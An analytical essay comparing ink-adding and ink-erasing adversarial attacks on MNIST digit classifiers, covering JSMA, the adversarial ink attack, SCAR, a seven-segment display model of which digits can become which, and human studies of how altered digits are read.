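A simpler explanation is that the remove-only attacker has fewer pixels to change. The cap allows 112 changes, which is 18% of the background but 75% of the ink in an average digit. An average 1 has only about 78 ink pixels, so the attacker would run out of ink before reaching the cap. There are also far fewer possible edits, with about 10³¹ ways to erase 30 of 150 ink pixels compared with about 10⁵¹ ways to fill 30 of 634 background pixels. As the attacker erases more, every attempt gets closer to the same blank image, which a network gives only one label.

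Scarce ink probably explains more than entropy does, but two results don't fit it well. Clothes fill more of a Fashion-MNIST picture than digits fill of an MNIST one, so removing should be at less of a disadvantage there. In the untargeted runs above, it was at a much greater one, needing 33.2 pixels against 18.8. (With the easiest target it was ahead, so the evidence is mixed.)

The ten-digit test is harder to explain. If about a third of removals fail because the digits contain too little ink, removal should not have reached all 90 labels. Lifting the cap lets an attacker erase the remaining quarter of an average digit, but very little of the digit is left by then. Papernot and colleagues also noted that the removals in this test seemed harder to see than the additions, which is odd for digits that had lost most of their ink. The ten digits may have been easy by chance, or the capped attack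 may have used many of its rounds on pixels that had no ink to remove.

### Does the search waste rounds on blank pixels?

The printed algorithm can pick pixels that are already blank, because it doesn't exclude them at the start and the removing map doesn't account for a pixel's value. If the target is a 1, for example, ink far to the left or right of the stroke would lower the score for "1", so blank pixels there can pass the removing test even though they have no ink to remove. If the attack picks two of them, it uses up one of its 56 rounds without changing the image.

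Without a cap, rounds spent on blank pixels only slow the attack, because it drops each blank pixel from the search after trying it and eventually reaches the ink. With a cap, these rounds can make an attack fail that might otherwise have succeeded. This would explain both the 90 successes out of 90 and the 64.7%, but it is a conjecture, because Papernot and colleagues do not say whether their program excluded blank pixels.

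The printed steps also do not clip pixel values to the valid range, so a program that followed them literally would lower a blank pixel from 0 to −1. That value is invalid, but it would change the network's scores, and most picture viewers would still show the pixel as blank. The paper describes added pixels as always ending at exactly 1, so the actual program probably did clip.

Later programmers mostly noticed the problem with blank pixels. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual of a library of attacks and defences, describes a search that starts by excluding pixels already at their maximum when adding, and pixels already at their minimum when removing. Torchattacks, another library, searches only pixels above 0.01 when removing, which also excludes the faintest ink.

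CleverHans, the library that Combey and colleagues used for their JSMA runs, also excludes blank pixels, but its published code appears to have a sign error. The user requests removal by setting θ to a negative number, but the code subtracts θ, which raises the chosen pixels. It then applies only the lower bound, so setting θ to −1 takes a pixel at full ink from 1 to 2. Anyone who used this code to measure erasing instead measured a form of adding that allows invalid pixel values. The error doesn't affect the adding results of Combey and colleagues.

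MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.jsma* (2019) starts its search with every pixel, as the 2015 algorithm does. By default it allows 1,000 rounds, and 392 are enough to try all 784 pixels once, so an unsuccessful pick usually only slows the attack. If a user lowered the limit to 56 rounds to match the 2015 experiment, unsuccessful picks would again use up rounds the attack needs.

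Two programs that offer "JSMA with negative θ" can therefore run different attacks. A success rate for erasing means little unless the experimenters state the starting rule and check that the attack reduced the amount of ink.

### Random flips on enlarged digits

An attack's success rate depends on both the network and the search for changes that fool it. Making changes at random removes the effect of the search. Cheng and Hu (2020), in *Architectural Resilience to Foreground-and-Background Adversarial Noise*, flipped randomly chosen pixels and counted how many digits the network still classified correctly.

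They enlarged the MNIST images from 28 by 28 to 56 by 56 and flipped blocks of 2 by 2, so that each flip covered the area of one original pixel. They tested four convolutional networks and a simple network with one hidden layer, using up to 200 flips in steps of ten. Without flips, the convolutional networks were 98.7% to 99.3% accurate, and the simple network was 97.1%.

| Accuracy (%) | 40 flips, ink erased | 40 flips, ink added | 200 flips, ink erased | 200 flips, ink added |
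|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 87.9 | 81.6 | 44.7 | 51.3 |
| ResNet-50V2 | 93.2 | 94.3 | 48.9 | 55.9 |
| VGG-19 | 97.4 | 94.5 | 74.8 | 62.1 |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 92.1 | 86.0 | 53.1 | 13.3 |
| One hidden layer | 87.4 | 89.1 | 40.6 | 39.6 |

After 200 flips, erasing lowered accuracy more than adding did on the two ResNets, but adding lowered it more on VGG-19 and far more on EfficientNet-B1. The two were about equally effective on the simple network. Which one is more effective can also change with the number of flips. On ResNet-50, adding was more effective at 40 flips, but by 100 flips erasing was more effective, with accuracy at 69.0% compared with 70.9% for adding.

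The formula behind the erasing columns doesn't always erase. It takes a pixel with a stored value b above 0 and replaces that value with (255 − b)/2, rounded down. A pixel at 255 becomes 0, as intended, but a pixel at 50 becomes 102, and any chosen pixel below 85 gains ink. A pixel that doesn't land on 0 can also be picked again, and repeated flips bring it towards 85, a third of full ink.

This matters most at 200 flips, which is more than the 150 ink pixels in an average digit. If every flip had removed a different ink pixel, most images would have been blank. VGG-19 still classified three quarters of them correctly, so much of the ink must have survived, either because the flips changed the same pixels repeatedly or because they left grey behind. The results at 40 flips better reflect the effect of erasing, although the formula still darkens some faint edges there.

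The same number of flips also changes a much larger share of the ink than of the background. On an average digit, 40 flips cover 27% of the ink but only 6% of the background, and 200 flips cover 32% of the background. The first and last columns of the table therefore compare roughly equal shares. In that comparison, adding lowers accuracy much more for all five networks, to between 13% and 62%, compared with 87% to 97% for erasing.

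When an attacker is limited by the number of pixels changed, erasing and drawing should be compared at equal pixel counts, and neither is consistently more effective. Comparing equal shares of the strokes and the background makes more sense for damage that affects each part of a surface at the same rate, such as ink flaking off the strokes or dirt spreading over the paper.

### Why the order depends on the network

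Cheng and Hu suggest that residual connections, which let a signal skip some of a network's layers, make networks less resistant to noise in general. That can't explain whether erasing or adding does more damage, because ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B1 both have residual connections, yet after 200 flips erasing was worse for one and adding was much worse for the other.

Differences in how the networks combine neighbouring pixels could contribute. Random adding scatters isolated specks over areas that are blank in every training image, while random erasing leaves holes in strokes but keeps most of the pixels around them. A network that averages neighbouring pixels early on would smooth out both, while one that responds strongly to small bright spots would be affected more by the specks. The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities.

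Some of the gap between EfficientNet-B1 and VGG-19 could come from variation between training runs rather than from architecture. Cheng and Hu describe repeating the evaluation and averaging the results, but they don't mention retraining the networks. Two training runs of the same design can end with different slopes in areas where the training images are always blank, because the training data barely constrain how a network responds to ink there.

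Which pixels an attack changes matters far more than whether it adds or erases them. Adding 40 random pixels made the five networks misread between 5% and 18% of the digits, counting any wrong label. JSMA reached one particular wrong label in 97% of attempts, adding about 32 chosen pixels per success. The networks differ, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The same holds for erasing. The networks still read at least 87% of the digits correctly after 40 random flips, while JSMA reached its chosen label 64.7% of the time.

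### Measurements on newer networks

Few studies seem to have measured one-way attacks on current networks. *FastJSMA* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the most direct recent successor to JSMA, replaces JSMA's full table of slopes with two gradient calculations. The paper tests the attack with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but not on MNIST, and reports no separate results for raising and lowering pixels.

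The labels g⁺ and g⁻ in their method refer to classes, not to the direction in which pixels move. One gradient mainly raises the scores of other classes, and the other mainly lowers the score of the current class. When the attack could change eight pixels, it fooled the network on 30.7% of CIFAR-10 images with only the first gradient, 35.8% with only the second, and 44.0% with both. These figures don't show whether adding beats removing, because either gradient can lead the attack to brighten or darken a given pixel.

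Gao and colleagues say JSMA has been neglected because the computation it needs rises with the square of the number of pixels, and the original ran out of memory on ImageNet. This is not an obstacle on MNIST, where Combey and colleagues attacked 1,000 test digits in about 250 seconds on a single graphics processor by processing images in batches. An erasing run the size of the 2015 one, with blank pixels excluded from the start, should take about as long and would show how much of the 32-point gap came from wasted rounds.

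## Which digits can become which by erasing alone?

Erasing the left side of an 8 leaves a 3, but erasing can't turn a 3 into an 8. An overall success rate doesn't show such differences between pairs of digits. On a seven-segment display, like a calculator's, each digit is a fixed set of lit segments, so one digit can become another by erasing alone exactly when it contains all of the other digit's segments.

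### The 21 erasures on a seven-segment display

By convention, the letters a to f label the outer segments clockwise from the top, and g labels the middle bar. The table uses the 6 with a top bar and the 9 with a bottom bar.

| Digit | Lit segments | What it can become by erasing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a b c d e f | 1, 7 |
| 1 | b c | nothing |
| 2 | a b d e g | nothing |
| 3 | a b c d g | 1, 7 |
| 4 | b c f g | 1 |
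| 5 | a c d f g | nothing |
| 6 | a c d e f g | 5 |
| 7 | a b c | 1 |
| 8 | a b c d e f g | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 |
| 9 | a b c d f g | 1, 3, 4, 5, 7 |

The ten digits form 90 ordered pairs of a starting digit and a different target digit. Erasing alone is enough for 21 of these pairs, adding alone is enough for the same 21 in reverse, and the other 48 need both. For example, turning a 2 into a 5 requires switching off segments b and e and switching on segments c and f.

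Erasing segments can turn an 8 into any other digit, but it can't turn a 1, 2 or 5 into another digit. The 2 and 5 have five segments each, but neither contains all the segments of another digit. The 1 is the easiest digit to reach because six other digits contain it.

Seven of the erasures remove a single segment: 8 to 0, 8 to 6, 8 to 9, 9 to 3, 9 to 5, 6 to 5 and 7 to 1. The largest, 8 to 1, removes five.

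The list depends on the shapes of the digits. If the 6 and the 9 are drawn without tails, it shrinks to 18 pairs, because a 9 no longer contains a 3 or a 5 and a 6 no longer contains a 5. Handwriting varies much more than this, so the list is only a rough guide to MNIST.

Researchers have long used the same display to test classifiers. In *LED Display Domain* (Breiman, Friedman and colleagues, 1988), each segment has a 10% chance of being in the wrong state, and even the best possible classifier is right only 74% of the time. Some faults turn one digit into a perfect copy of another, and no classifier can tell the two apart. The direction of the faults also matters. If all digits are equally common, a displayed 8 was meant to be an 8 about 73% of the time, because a 0, 6 or 9 with one extra lit segment looks identical. If segments could only fail by going dark, a displayed 8 would always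 be a true 8.

### Which labels were hardest to reach by drawing

Papernot and colleagues tried to turn each of the 10,000 test digits into all nine wrong labels by adding content, and they broke down the results by pair of original and target digits. The labels 1 and 7 were very hard to produce, while 0, 8 and 9 were easy.

This roughly matches the display. Adding segments can turn all nine other digits into an 8, five digits into a 9, and two into a 0. No digit can become a 1, and only a 1 can become a 7. An attacker who wants the label "1" usually starts with ink that counts against a 1, and an add-only attack can't remove it. The display fits less well for 2 and 5. No digit can become either of them by adding segments, so they should be as hard to produce as 1, but Papernot and colleagues don't single them out.

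The display also matches which digits were easy or hard to start from, except for 9. Digits 1 and 7 were easy, and 0, 2 and 8 were hard. When segments can only be added, a 1 can become six other digits and a 7 can become four, while a 0 or a 2 can become only an 8, and an 8 can't become any other digit. A 9 can also become only an 8, but it was easy to start from.

The network's confidence may explain some of this. Papernot and colleagues tracked the class probabilities during the attacks and found that the difficult pairs needed more changes to displace the original label. After that, the number of further changes needed to reach the target was similar across pairs. They link this to the network recognising some digits more confidently than others, a difference that a list of segments doesn't show.

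Shape can also be a poor guide to which changes are easy. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* gives 0 to 8 as an example of an easy change, and on the display it requires adding only the middle bar. But in the two-sided attacks described below, which used a different network and measured L2 size, the easiest target for a 0 was most often 5 and almost never 8.

### Measuring how hard a pair is

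A success rate under one cap doesn't distinguish a pair that fails narrowly from one that fails badly. Papernot and colleagues therefore repeated the adding attack under nine caps, from 0.3% to 38.3% of the pixels. For each pair and each cap they recorded the success rate τ and the average share of pixels changed, ε. They define the hardness of turning source s into target t as the area under the curve of ε against τ:

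H(s, t) = ∫ ε(s, t, τ) dτ

In practice they estimate it by joining the nine measured points with straight lines. If raising the cap takes the success rate from 50% to 100%, and the average change from 2% to 4% of the pixels, that stretch of the curve contributes 0.5 × 3% = 1.5%.

This measure works for adding because nearly every pair eventually succeeds, but it would work poorly for erasing. A pair that never succeeds has a success rate of zero under every cap, so its area is zero and the formula ranks it as the easiest. Anyone comparing adding with erasing would have to penalize failures.

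They also propose a prediction that doesn't require running the attack. The adversarial distance of an image from a target class is the share of entries in the first adversarial saliency map that are zero:

A(x, t) = 1 − (number of entries with a positive score) / (total number of entries)

A distance close to 1 means that few changes pass the attack's test, so the target should be hard to reach. When this distance was calculated for pairs of pixels and averaged over 1,000 digits, its pattern across digit pairs was similar to that of the measured hardness. A version for erasing would have to use the removing map and leave out blank pixels.

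Papernot and colleagues didn't break down the results of their removal-only attack this way. Based on the display, the order of the targets should reverse, with 1 and 7 becoming easy targets and 8 a hard one. The closest thing to a test of this is an attack that doesn't change the background.

### The adversarial ink attack

*Adversarial Ink* limits the change to each pixel to a fraction of that pixel's value. The constraint on the change δ is

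|δ_i| ≤ ε x_i for every pixel i

With ε = 0.2, a pixel at full ink can change by 0.2, a pixel at 0.5 can change by 0.1, and a blank pixel can't change. The attack looks for the smallest ε that produces the chosen label.

This is hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so the attack replaces the network with a linear approximation around the current image. If z(x) is the list of ten scores and A is the Jacobian, the table of slopes for every class and pixel, then

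z(x + δ) ≈ z(x) + Aδ

It then writes the change as δ = Dv. Here v_i is the relative change to pixel i, and D is a matrix with the pixel values on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The smallest ε that allows a given change is the largest |v_i|, so the linearised problem is

minimise max |v_i| subject to A D v = ŷ − z(x)

where ŷ is the list of scores after the change. The attacker doesn't need to choose all ten new scores. The search chooses them together with v, on the condition that the target's score is at least as high as any other.

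Because the approximation is good only near the current image, the attack solves this problem, moves only a tenth of the way to the solution and recalculates the slopes. The experiments used 30 such rounds. The attack then looks for the smallest multiple of the total change that produces the target label, clipping pixel values to between 0 and 1. It gives up if the change would need a larger L2 norm than the image.

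This version is Algorithm 3 in the paper. It minimises the largest relative change to any pixel, so once one pixel has changed by some percentage, every other inked pixel can change by the same percentage without increasing that maximum. As a result, large areas of ink fade to grey. Algorithm 4 instead minimises the L2 size of the actual change, Dv, which makes the edits less noticeable.

If two full-ink pixels have margin slopes of 0.5 and 0.1, and the attacker needs to lower the margin by 0.3, Algorithm 3 fades both pixels by 50%, because 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.3. Algorithm 4 fades the first by about 58% and the second by about 12%, concentrating the change where it has the most effect. The L2 size of the change is 0.71 with Algorithm 3 and 0.59 with Algorithm 4.

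Algorithm 4 can add some ink, although *Adversarial Ink* says it "may only take away ink". The constraint doesn't restrict the sign of a change, so grey pixels can darken as well as fade. Algorithm 4 is looser still, because it no longer minimises the relative change. A faint pixel at 0.1 could rise to 1, and only blank pixels have to stay as they are. Most of the change is probably removal, since full ink can't get darker, but the grey edges of a stroke leave some room to thicken it. Requiring every v_i to be zero or negative would make either algorithm a remove-only attack.

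### How the easiest target shifts

Like Algorithm 4, Algorithm 2 minimises the L2 size of the change over repeated linear approximations, but it can change any pixel in either direction. *Adversarial Ink* ran both on 1,000 images and recorded which wrong label required the smallest change for each image. The network had a single hidden layer of 100 units and 97% test accuracy.

| Change | Easiest target, Algorithm 2 (any pixel) | Easiest target, Algorithm 4 (ink only) | What the display requires |
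|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 4 | 0.23 | 0.63 | erasing |
| 9 to 7 | 0.42 | 0.24 | erasing |
| 3 to 7 | 0.04 | 0.10 | erasing |
| 4 to 9 | 0.64 | 0.36 | adding |
| 1 to 3 | 0.42 | 0.18 | adding |
| 1 to 7 | 0.28 | 0.15 | adding |
| 4 to 8 | 0.10 | 0.25 | adding |
| 5 to 8 | 0.13 | 0.26 | adding |
| 7 to 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | both |
| 6 to 4 | 0.02 | 0.29 | both |

Each figure is a share of the images of the starting digit. For 23% of the 9s, for instance, "4" was the easiest label for Algorithm 2 to produce.

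The clearest shift is from 9 to 4. Many people write a 4 with an open top, and *Adversarial Ink* points out that this looks like a 9 with the upper part of its loop missing. On the display with tails, turning a 9 into a 4 takes two erasures and turning it into a 3 or a 5 takes one, yet 3 and 5 were each the easiest target for just 2% of the 9s. A 9 without a tail fits the results much better. Removing its top bar makes it a 4, removing two segments makes it a 7, and no erasure can make it a 3 or a 5.

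Each image has only one easiest label, so when 4 becomes the easiest for more 9s, other labels must be the easiest for fewer. The fall in 9 to 7 therefore doesn't mean that this change became harder compared with other erasures in general. A 9 could be as easy to turn into a 7 as before, but now even easier to turn into a 4.

*Adversarial Ink*'s other example, 3 to 7, is weak evidence. If the 1,000 images contained about 100 of each digit, the rise from 0.04 to 0.10 is about six images. The change in 9 to 4 is about 40 images, which is far too many to be chance. "4" was also the easiest label for 59% of the 9s under Algorithm 3, according to the appendix, so the shift from 9 to 4 doesn't depend on which measure of size the ink attack minimises.

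The 1s were misclassified as several different digits. Under Algorithm 2, 70% of them were labelled 3 or 7. Under Algorithm 4, the labels 2, 3, 7 and 8 each took between 15% and 19%. *Adversarial Ink* attributes this spread to the lack of any obvious way to remove ink from a 1 to make another digit. That fits the display, where erasing part of a 1 cannot produce another digit.

These examples overstate the display's accuracy. Averaged over the ten starting digits, the easiest target was one of the 21 pure erasures 26% of the time under both Algorithm 2 and Algorithm 4, compared with 23% if targets were chosen at random. The share of pure additions fell only slightly, from 29% under Algorithm 2 to 28% under Algorithm 4. If confining the attack to ink mainly pushed it towards digits that erasing can produce, the share of erasures should have risen and the share of additions should have fallen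 a lot.

The changes from 4 to 8 and from 5 to 8 are the hardest to reconcile with the display. For both digits, 8 became the easiest target about twice as often or more when the attack could not change the background, although making a real 8 would require drawing there. Darkening grey edges might contribute, but it can't close the open side of a 5.

### Why an attack can succeed on a forbidden pair

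The display has 2⁷ = 128 possible patterns, and only ten of them are digits. A classifier still has to label the other 118. Suppose it chooses the digit that differs from the pattern in the fewest segments. An attacker can't turn a 5 into a 4 by erasing, but can erase enough of a 5 that this classifier labels it "4". Erasing the top and bottom bars leaves segments c, f and g, which don't form a digit but are one segment away from a 4 and two away from a 5.

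Going through all the patterns in this way, and not counting ties, adds 11 pairs to the list:

- from 0 to 2 and 5
- from 2 to 1 and 7
- from 5 to 1, 4 and 7
- from 6 to 1, 2, 4 and 7

The attacker can now reach 32 of the 90 pairs by erasing alone. A 1 still can't become any other digit, because even a fully dark display is closer to a 1 than to anything else. The 32 pairs include 6 to 4, which rose from 0.02 to 0.29 in the ink attack, but still not 4 to 8 or 5 to 8.

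An attacker has more options against a neural network because it doesn't compare images with ten templates. The attack only has to make the target's score the highest, which it can do without raising that score. Suppose a picture of a 7 scores 5 for "7" and 3 for "8", and erasing one piece of ink lowers these scores to 2 and 2.5. The label then becomes "8" if no other class scores higher, because the score for "7" fell further than the score for "8".

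An attack that works on the margin would erase that piece of ink. JSMA would erase it only if it could pair it with another piece whose removal would raise the score for "8" by more than erasing the first would lower it. This could be another reason JSMA's removing attack did worse than its adding attack under a cap.

In practice, attacks can succeed on pairs that the display rules out. *Adversarial Ink* opens with a 7 that Algorithm 4 turned into an "8" without touching the background, which would require adding four segments on the display. JSMA's 90 successful erasures without a cap included all 69 such pairs. Combey and colleagues also show their add-only attacks turning a 1 into a "5", although on the display this would require removing the 1's upper-right segment.

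*A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs* (2026) describes adversarial examples as lying in the gap between the boundary where the network changes its label and the boundary where a perfect classifier would. The list of 21 concerns only the perfect classifier's boundary, because it covers changes from one real digit to another. A one-way rule limits which images an attacker can reach, but some reachable images can still be in the gap.

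Researchers don't agree on why the gap exists. According to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), one common explanation is that networks work well on images like those in their training data and badly on unfamiliar ones. A 7 with odd patches of faded ink would be unfamiliar. The paper says this can't be the whole reason, because an earlier study also found adversarial examples among natural-looking images.

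### How much do the shapes still matter?

The edits are related to the shapes of digits. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, computed two-sided gradient changes for a set of MNIST digits and then made the changes ten times larger. At their original size, the changes did not visibly alter the digits. After magnification, a 2 lost its bottom right corner and resembled a 7, a 3 grew into an 8, and a 6 lost one part and gained another to become a 5.

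Only the 3 changes as it would on the segment display. On the display, turning a 2 into a 7 requires adding the lower-right segment, but a handwritten 2 often has a diagonal stroke that already looks like the stem of a 7, so erasing the base is enough. For the 6, erasing is enough on the display, but following the gradient both removed and added strokes.

Lyu and colleagues explain the pattern with the formula for the gradient. If p_k is the probability the network gives to class k, and t_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the gradient of the usual training loss is

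sum over k of (p_k − t_k) · (slopes of the score for class k)

Suppose that, for an image of a 3, the network assigns a probability of 0.70 to "3", 0.29 to "8" and almost nothing to the other digits. The weights are then −0.30 for the slopes of "3" and 0.29 for the slopes of "8", so a step that increases the loss removes features of a 3 and adds features of an 8. If the probabilities are spread over many classes, the step mixes many shapes and the result is blurry. This explanation assumes that each class's slopes roughly trace the shape of its digit, which is plausible for MNIST but less certain for more complex images.

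The formula also suggests that the network's second choice is a better guide to the easiest target than the digits' strokes are. Beerens and Higham, who had developed the ink attack, later found this in a much larger system that reads whole lines of handwriting (*Vulnerability Analysis of Transformer-based Optical Character Recognition to Adversarial Attacks*, 2023), though there they used ordinary two-sided changes. The nearest boundary was almost always the one with the second most likely piece of text. When they targeted the tenth most likely piece instead, the attack succeeded only about 25% of the time, while untargeted changes of the same size caused severe reading errors.

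A network can also make the opposite error, keeping the old label when an edit has changed the digit. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) constructed such edits on MNIST and compared the networks' labels with those of a group of people. Networks trained or certified to resist small changes were more vulnerable to these edits than ordinary networks. The 21 erasures are natural candidates for this attack, since a network that is insensitive to a missing stroke will still label an 8 as "8" after someone erases it into a 3.

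## How natural do the altered digits look, and do people still read them correctly?

An altered digit can look realistic in three senses. People may not notice the change. They may notice it but think it could have an everyday cause, such as a pen running dry. Or the altered image may be a convincing example of another digit.

How natural an altered digit looks doesn't determine whether people still read it correctly. If an attacker adds a single speck of full ink to the corner of a 7, most people will notice it, assume it is dust and still read a 7. If an attacker cleanly erases the left side of an 8, people who never saw the original will see an ordinary 3 and notice nothing odd. Most experiments with people have only asked them to name the digit, which doesn't directly test whether they noticed a change or found it plausible.

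### What people read in the 2015 study

Papernot and colleagues tested their JSMA images on 349 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They asked participants whether each image was a digit and, if so, which one. They ran three experiments, using unaltered digits, digits with varying numbers of added pixels, and digits whose altered pixels were brightened or darkened by varying amounts.

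| Digits shown | Read correctly |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.3% |
| Full-strength removal | 90.5% |
| Full-strength addition | 90% |
| Full-strength addition, up to 14.29% of pixels | 90% |
| Full-strength addition, more than 14.29% of pixels | 71% |

The half-point difference between removal and addition is too small to be meaningful. The third experiment used 5,355 images, but Papernot and colleagues don't report how many of them had full-strength changes. Even with 1,000 images in each direction, the difference would have a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, more than twice its size. They also don't say whether they showed participants only successful attacks. If so, the removal images would exclude the third of attempts that failed.

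The 14.29% threshold equals JSMA's 112-pixel cap in the main experiments, so people read most digits correctly when the attack adds pixels within that cap. There is no matching curve for removal, and the same threshold probably wouldn't apply, because removing 112 pixels would erase most of an average digit.

The digits were easier to read when the attack changed each pixel less. When it raised or lowered pixels by at most 0.7, people read the digits about as well as unaltered ones. But the attack also changes more pixels when each change is smaller, so the version that changes the fewest pixels isn't the easiest to read.

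### Did people notice the changes?

Papernot and colleagues had the impression that removed ink is harder to see than added ink. The near-tie in reading accuracy is not evidence for or against this, because they never asked people whether an image looked altered, and someone can see thirty specks around a 7 and still read it as a 7.

Removing pixels should be less visible than adding them. An added pixel in an empty area contrasts with all eight of its neighbours. A removed pixel always comes from a stroke, and because MNIST strokes are narrow, it usually lies on or near an edge, where its loss makes the stroke slightly thinner or rougher. This is only an expectation, though, and a gap across the middle of a stroke could be as obvious as an added speck.

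Testing how natural the altered digits look would require a different question from testing whether people read them correctly. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports a survey of 330 people who first saw examples of altered and unaltered photographs, then judged whether each of 50 photographs had been altered. The same task would work for digits with added and removed ink, as long as it included enough unaltered digits to show how often people mistake them for altered ones.

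Counting pixels can't replace a test with people. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) measured the smallest change people could see in three photographs. Participants pressed a key to strengthen a change one step at a time and submitted the picture when it first looked different from the original. Of the 68 people who enrolled, 42 passed the attention checks.

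Two of the changes to a photograph of a cat each altered 288 red values. The median participant noticed the change at a strength of 62 levels out of 255 when the altered values were scattered at random, but at 37 when they were around the cat's eyes. At any given strength, the two changes are the same size under L0, L2, L∞ and every other Lp measure, so none of these measures can explain why people noticed the change around the eyes at a much lower strength.

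The mismatch between a change's measured size and its visibility can be large. On a photograph of a panda, Sen and colleagues compared a fast gradient sign attack, which spreads a faint change over the whole picture, with a change to 96 random pixels. At the point where people first noticed each change, the sum of the absolute changes was about 120 times larger for the gradient attack.

The experiment doesn't show whether people are more sensitive to brightening or darkening, because each artificial change raised dark values and lowered bright ones, and the same picture could contain both. Participants could also go back to the original at any time. Someone reading a handwritten digit usually has no original to compare it with, so they would probably miss some changes that these participants caught.

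### Smudges and blotchy pens

*Adversarial Ink* argues for realism in the second sense, meaning that the change has a plausible everyday cause. Its ink attack caused a 7 to be classified as an 8 without changing the background. DeepFool, a two-sided attack that looks for a small L2 change, produced the same label but left a grey smear over the background.

The smear results from measuring changes by their L2 size, which is smaller when the same total change is spread over more pixels. Raising 100 blank pixels by 0.1 has the same L2 size as filling in one pixel completely, but adds ten times as much ink. Since blank pixels can only gain ink, an add-only attack with an L2 limit could leave much the same smear.

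According to *Adversarial Ink*, the altered strokes could come from a blotchy pen, imperfect paper or uneven pressure. Beerens and Higham note that line quality, line continuity and pen control are among 21 features used to tell people's handwriting apart, so real writing varies in these ways. This suggests such strokes could occur in real handwriting, but they didn't ask people whether the altered digits looked natural.

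A broad grey patch in the middle of a thick stroke is plausible in handwriting on paper but unusual in an MNIST image. The original scans were pure black and white, so a patch of light ink would have become either full ink or a hole.

An attack that only adds or only removes ink can still make changes that have no plausible physical cause. A pen running dry fades a continuous length of stroke, and a smudge covers a continuous area. JSMA can choose pixels from anywhere in the picture, so it may change one pixel at the top of a digit and another at the bottom. To imitate a dry pen, an attack would also have to remove adjacent pixels along a stroke.

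The search can also penalise unnatural images, for instance with an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct ordinary digits. This favours images that resemble the training digits, which is closer to the third sense of realism than to the second.

### Hiding changes on the edges of strokes

Changes to a pure black-and-white image can't be faint, because each changed pixel switches fully between ink and background. *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (Balkanski, Chase and colleagues, 2020) introduces SCAR, an attack that places these changes on the edges of strokes to try to hide them.

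They started from a simpler attack that tries flipping each pixel in turn, keeps the flip that most reduces the network's confidence in the correct label, and repeats. It uses only the network's outputs, not its gradients. This attack changes few pixels, but many of them are conspicuous specks or holes. SCAR flips a pixel only if at least one of its neighbours, counting diagonals, has the opposite colour. Each flip therefore makes the stroke slightly thicker or thinner at that point.

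Balkanski and colleagues rounded the MNIST pixels to 0 or 1 and attacked 100 correctly classified digits, ten from each class. The attacks could flip at most one pixel for every five ink pixels in the digit. Against a convolutional network with 99.0% accuracy, the simpler attack needed at most seven flips to succeed on 80% of the digits. SCAR needed slightly more, and both attacks eventually succeeded on nearly every digit. An attack that picks pixels at random and flips them only if this lowers the network's confidence succeeded on about 40% before reaching the limit on flips.

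Balkanski and colleagues describe SCAR's changes as much less noticeable than those of the other attacks and show examples side by side, but they didn't test this on people. Still, the explanation is convincing, and it fits Sen and colleagues' finding that where a change falls can matter as much as its size.

SCAR can both thicken and thin strokes, but its edge rule would also work for an attacker limited to only adding or only removing ink. The rule would remove most of the advantage that an add-only attacker gets from the large blank background. For example, if a digit is a vertical stroke 2 pixels wide and 20 pixels long, all 40 ink pixels are on an edge, so a remove-only attacker can still choose any of them. An add-only attacker could choose from 744 blank pixels without the rule, but only 48 of them touch the stroke. At the first step, the rule cuts the add-only attacker's options from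 more than 18 times those of the remove-only attacker to 1.2 times.

The add-only attacker can still build outwards, because each filled pixel creates new edge pixels around it. With enough flips, the attacker could grow a new stroke from an old one and produce a different digit, even though each flip would be inconspicuous.

### Small edits that change the digit

*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) showed that the number of changed pixels is a poor guide to whether people will misread an image. The researchers altered 75 MNIST digits in two ways. First, they used JSMA, which could change at most 15% of the pixels and succeeded on 68 digits. Then a team member altered the digits in a photo editor, changing as few pixels as possible while trying to make both people and the network misread them. This person could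 see the network's output while working.

A different group of people saw each of the three sets, so nobody could compare a digit with its altered version. Each person labelled 25 images, choosing one of the ten digits each time.

| Images | People | Average pixels changed | Read as the original digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 73 | 0 | 95% |
| JSMA | 59 | 4.90% | 97% |
| Edited by hand | 69 | 4.48% | 3% |

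People read the JSMA images as accurately as the unaltered ones, but they almost never read the hand-edited images as the original digit, even though the hand edits changed slightly fewer pixels than JSMA did. The most common answer didn't match the original label for any of the 75 hand-edited digits. Participants rated their confidence in reading these digits at 4.19 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.47 for the unaltered digits, so they weren't just guessing.

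The 97% for JSMA is higher than the 90% that Papernot and colleagues found. The earlier study included images with larger changes and let people answer that an image was not a digit, and either of these could explain the difference. Sharif and colleagues don't report a separate result for removal, so their study doesn't help compare adding content with removing it.

A computer can also find small edits that change a digit's identity. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for doing this, and *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* develops it further. In one example, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5.

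The method doesn't use the network under attack. To alter an 8, it works as follows:

1. Take training images of other digits and try small rotations, shifts, shears and changes of size.
2. Find the transformed image that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels, perhaps a 3.
3. Mark the pixels where the two images differ by more than 0.5, and group these into clusters.
4. Try every combination of clusters, and use a network that generates digits to judge which result looks most like a real 3.

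The last step leaves out differences that don't matter, such as extra ink at the bottom of the 3. On average, it halved the number of changed pixels. The final edits changed 25.9 pixels on average, or 3.3% of the image.

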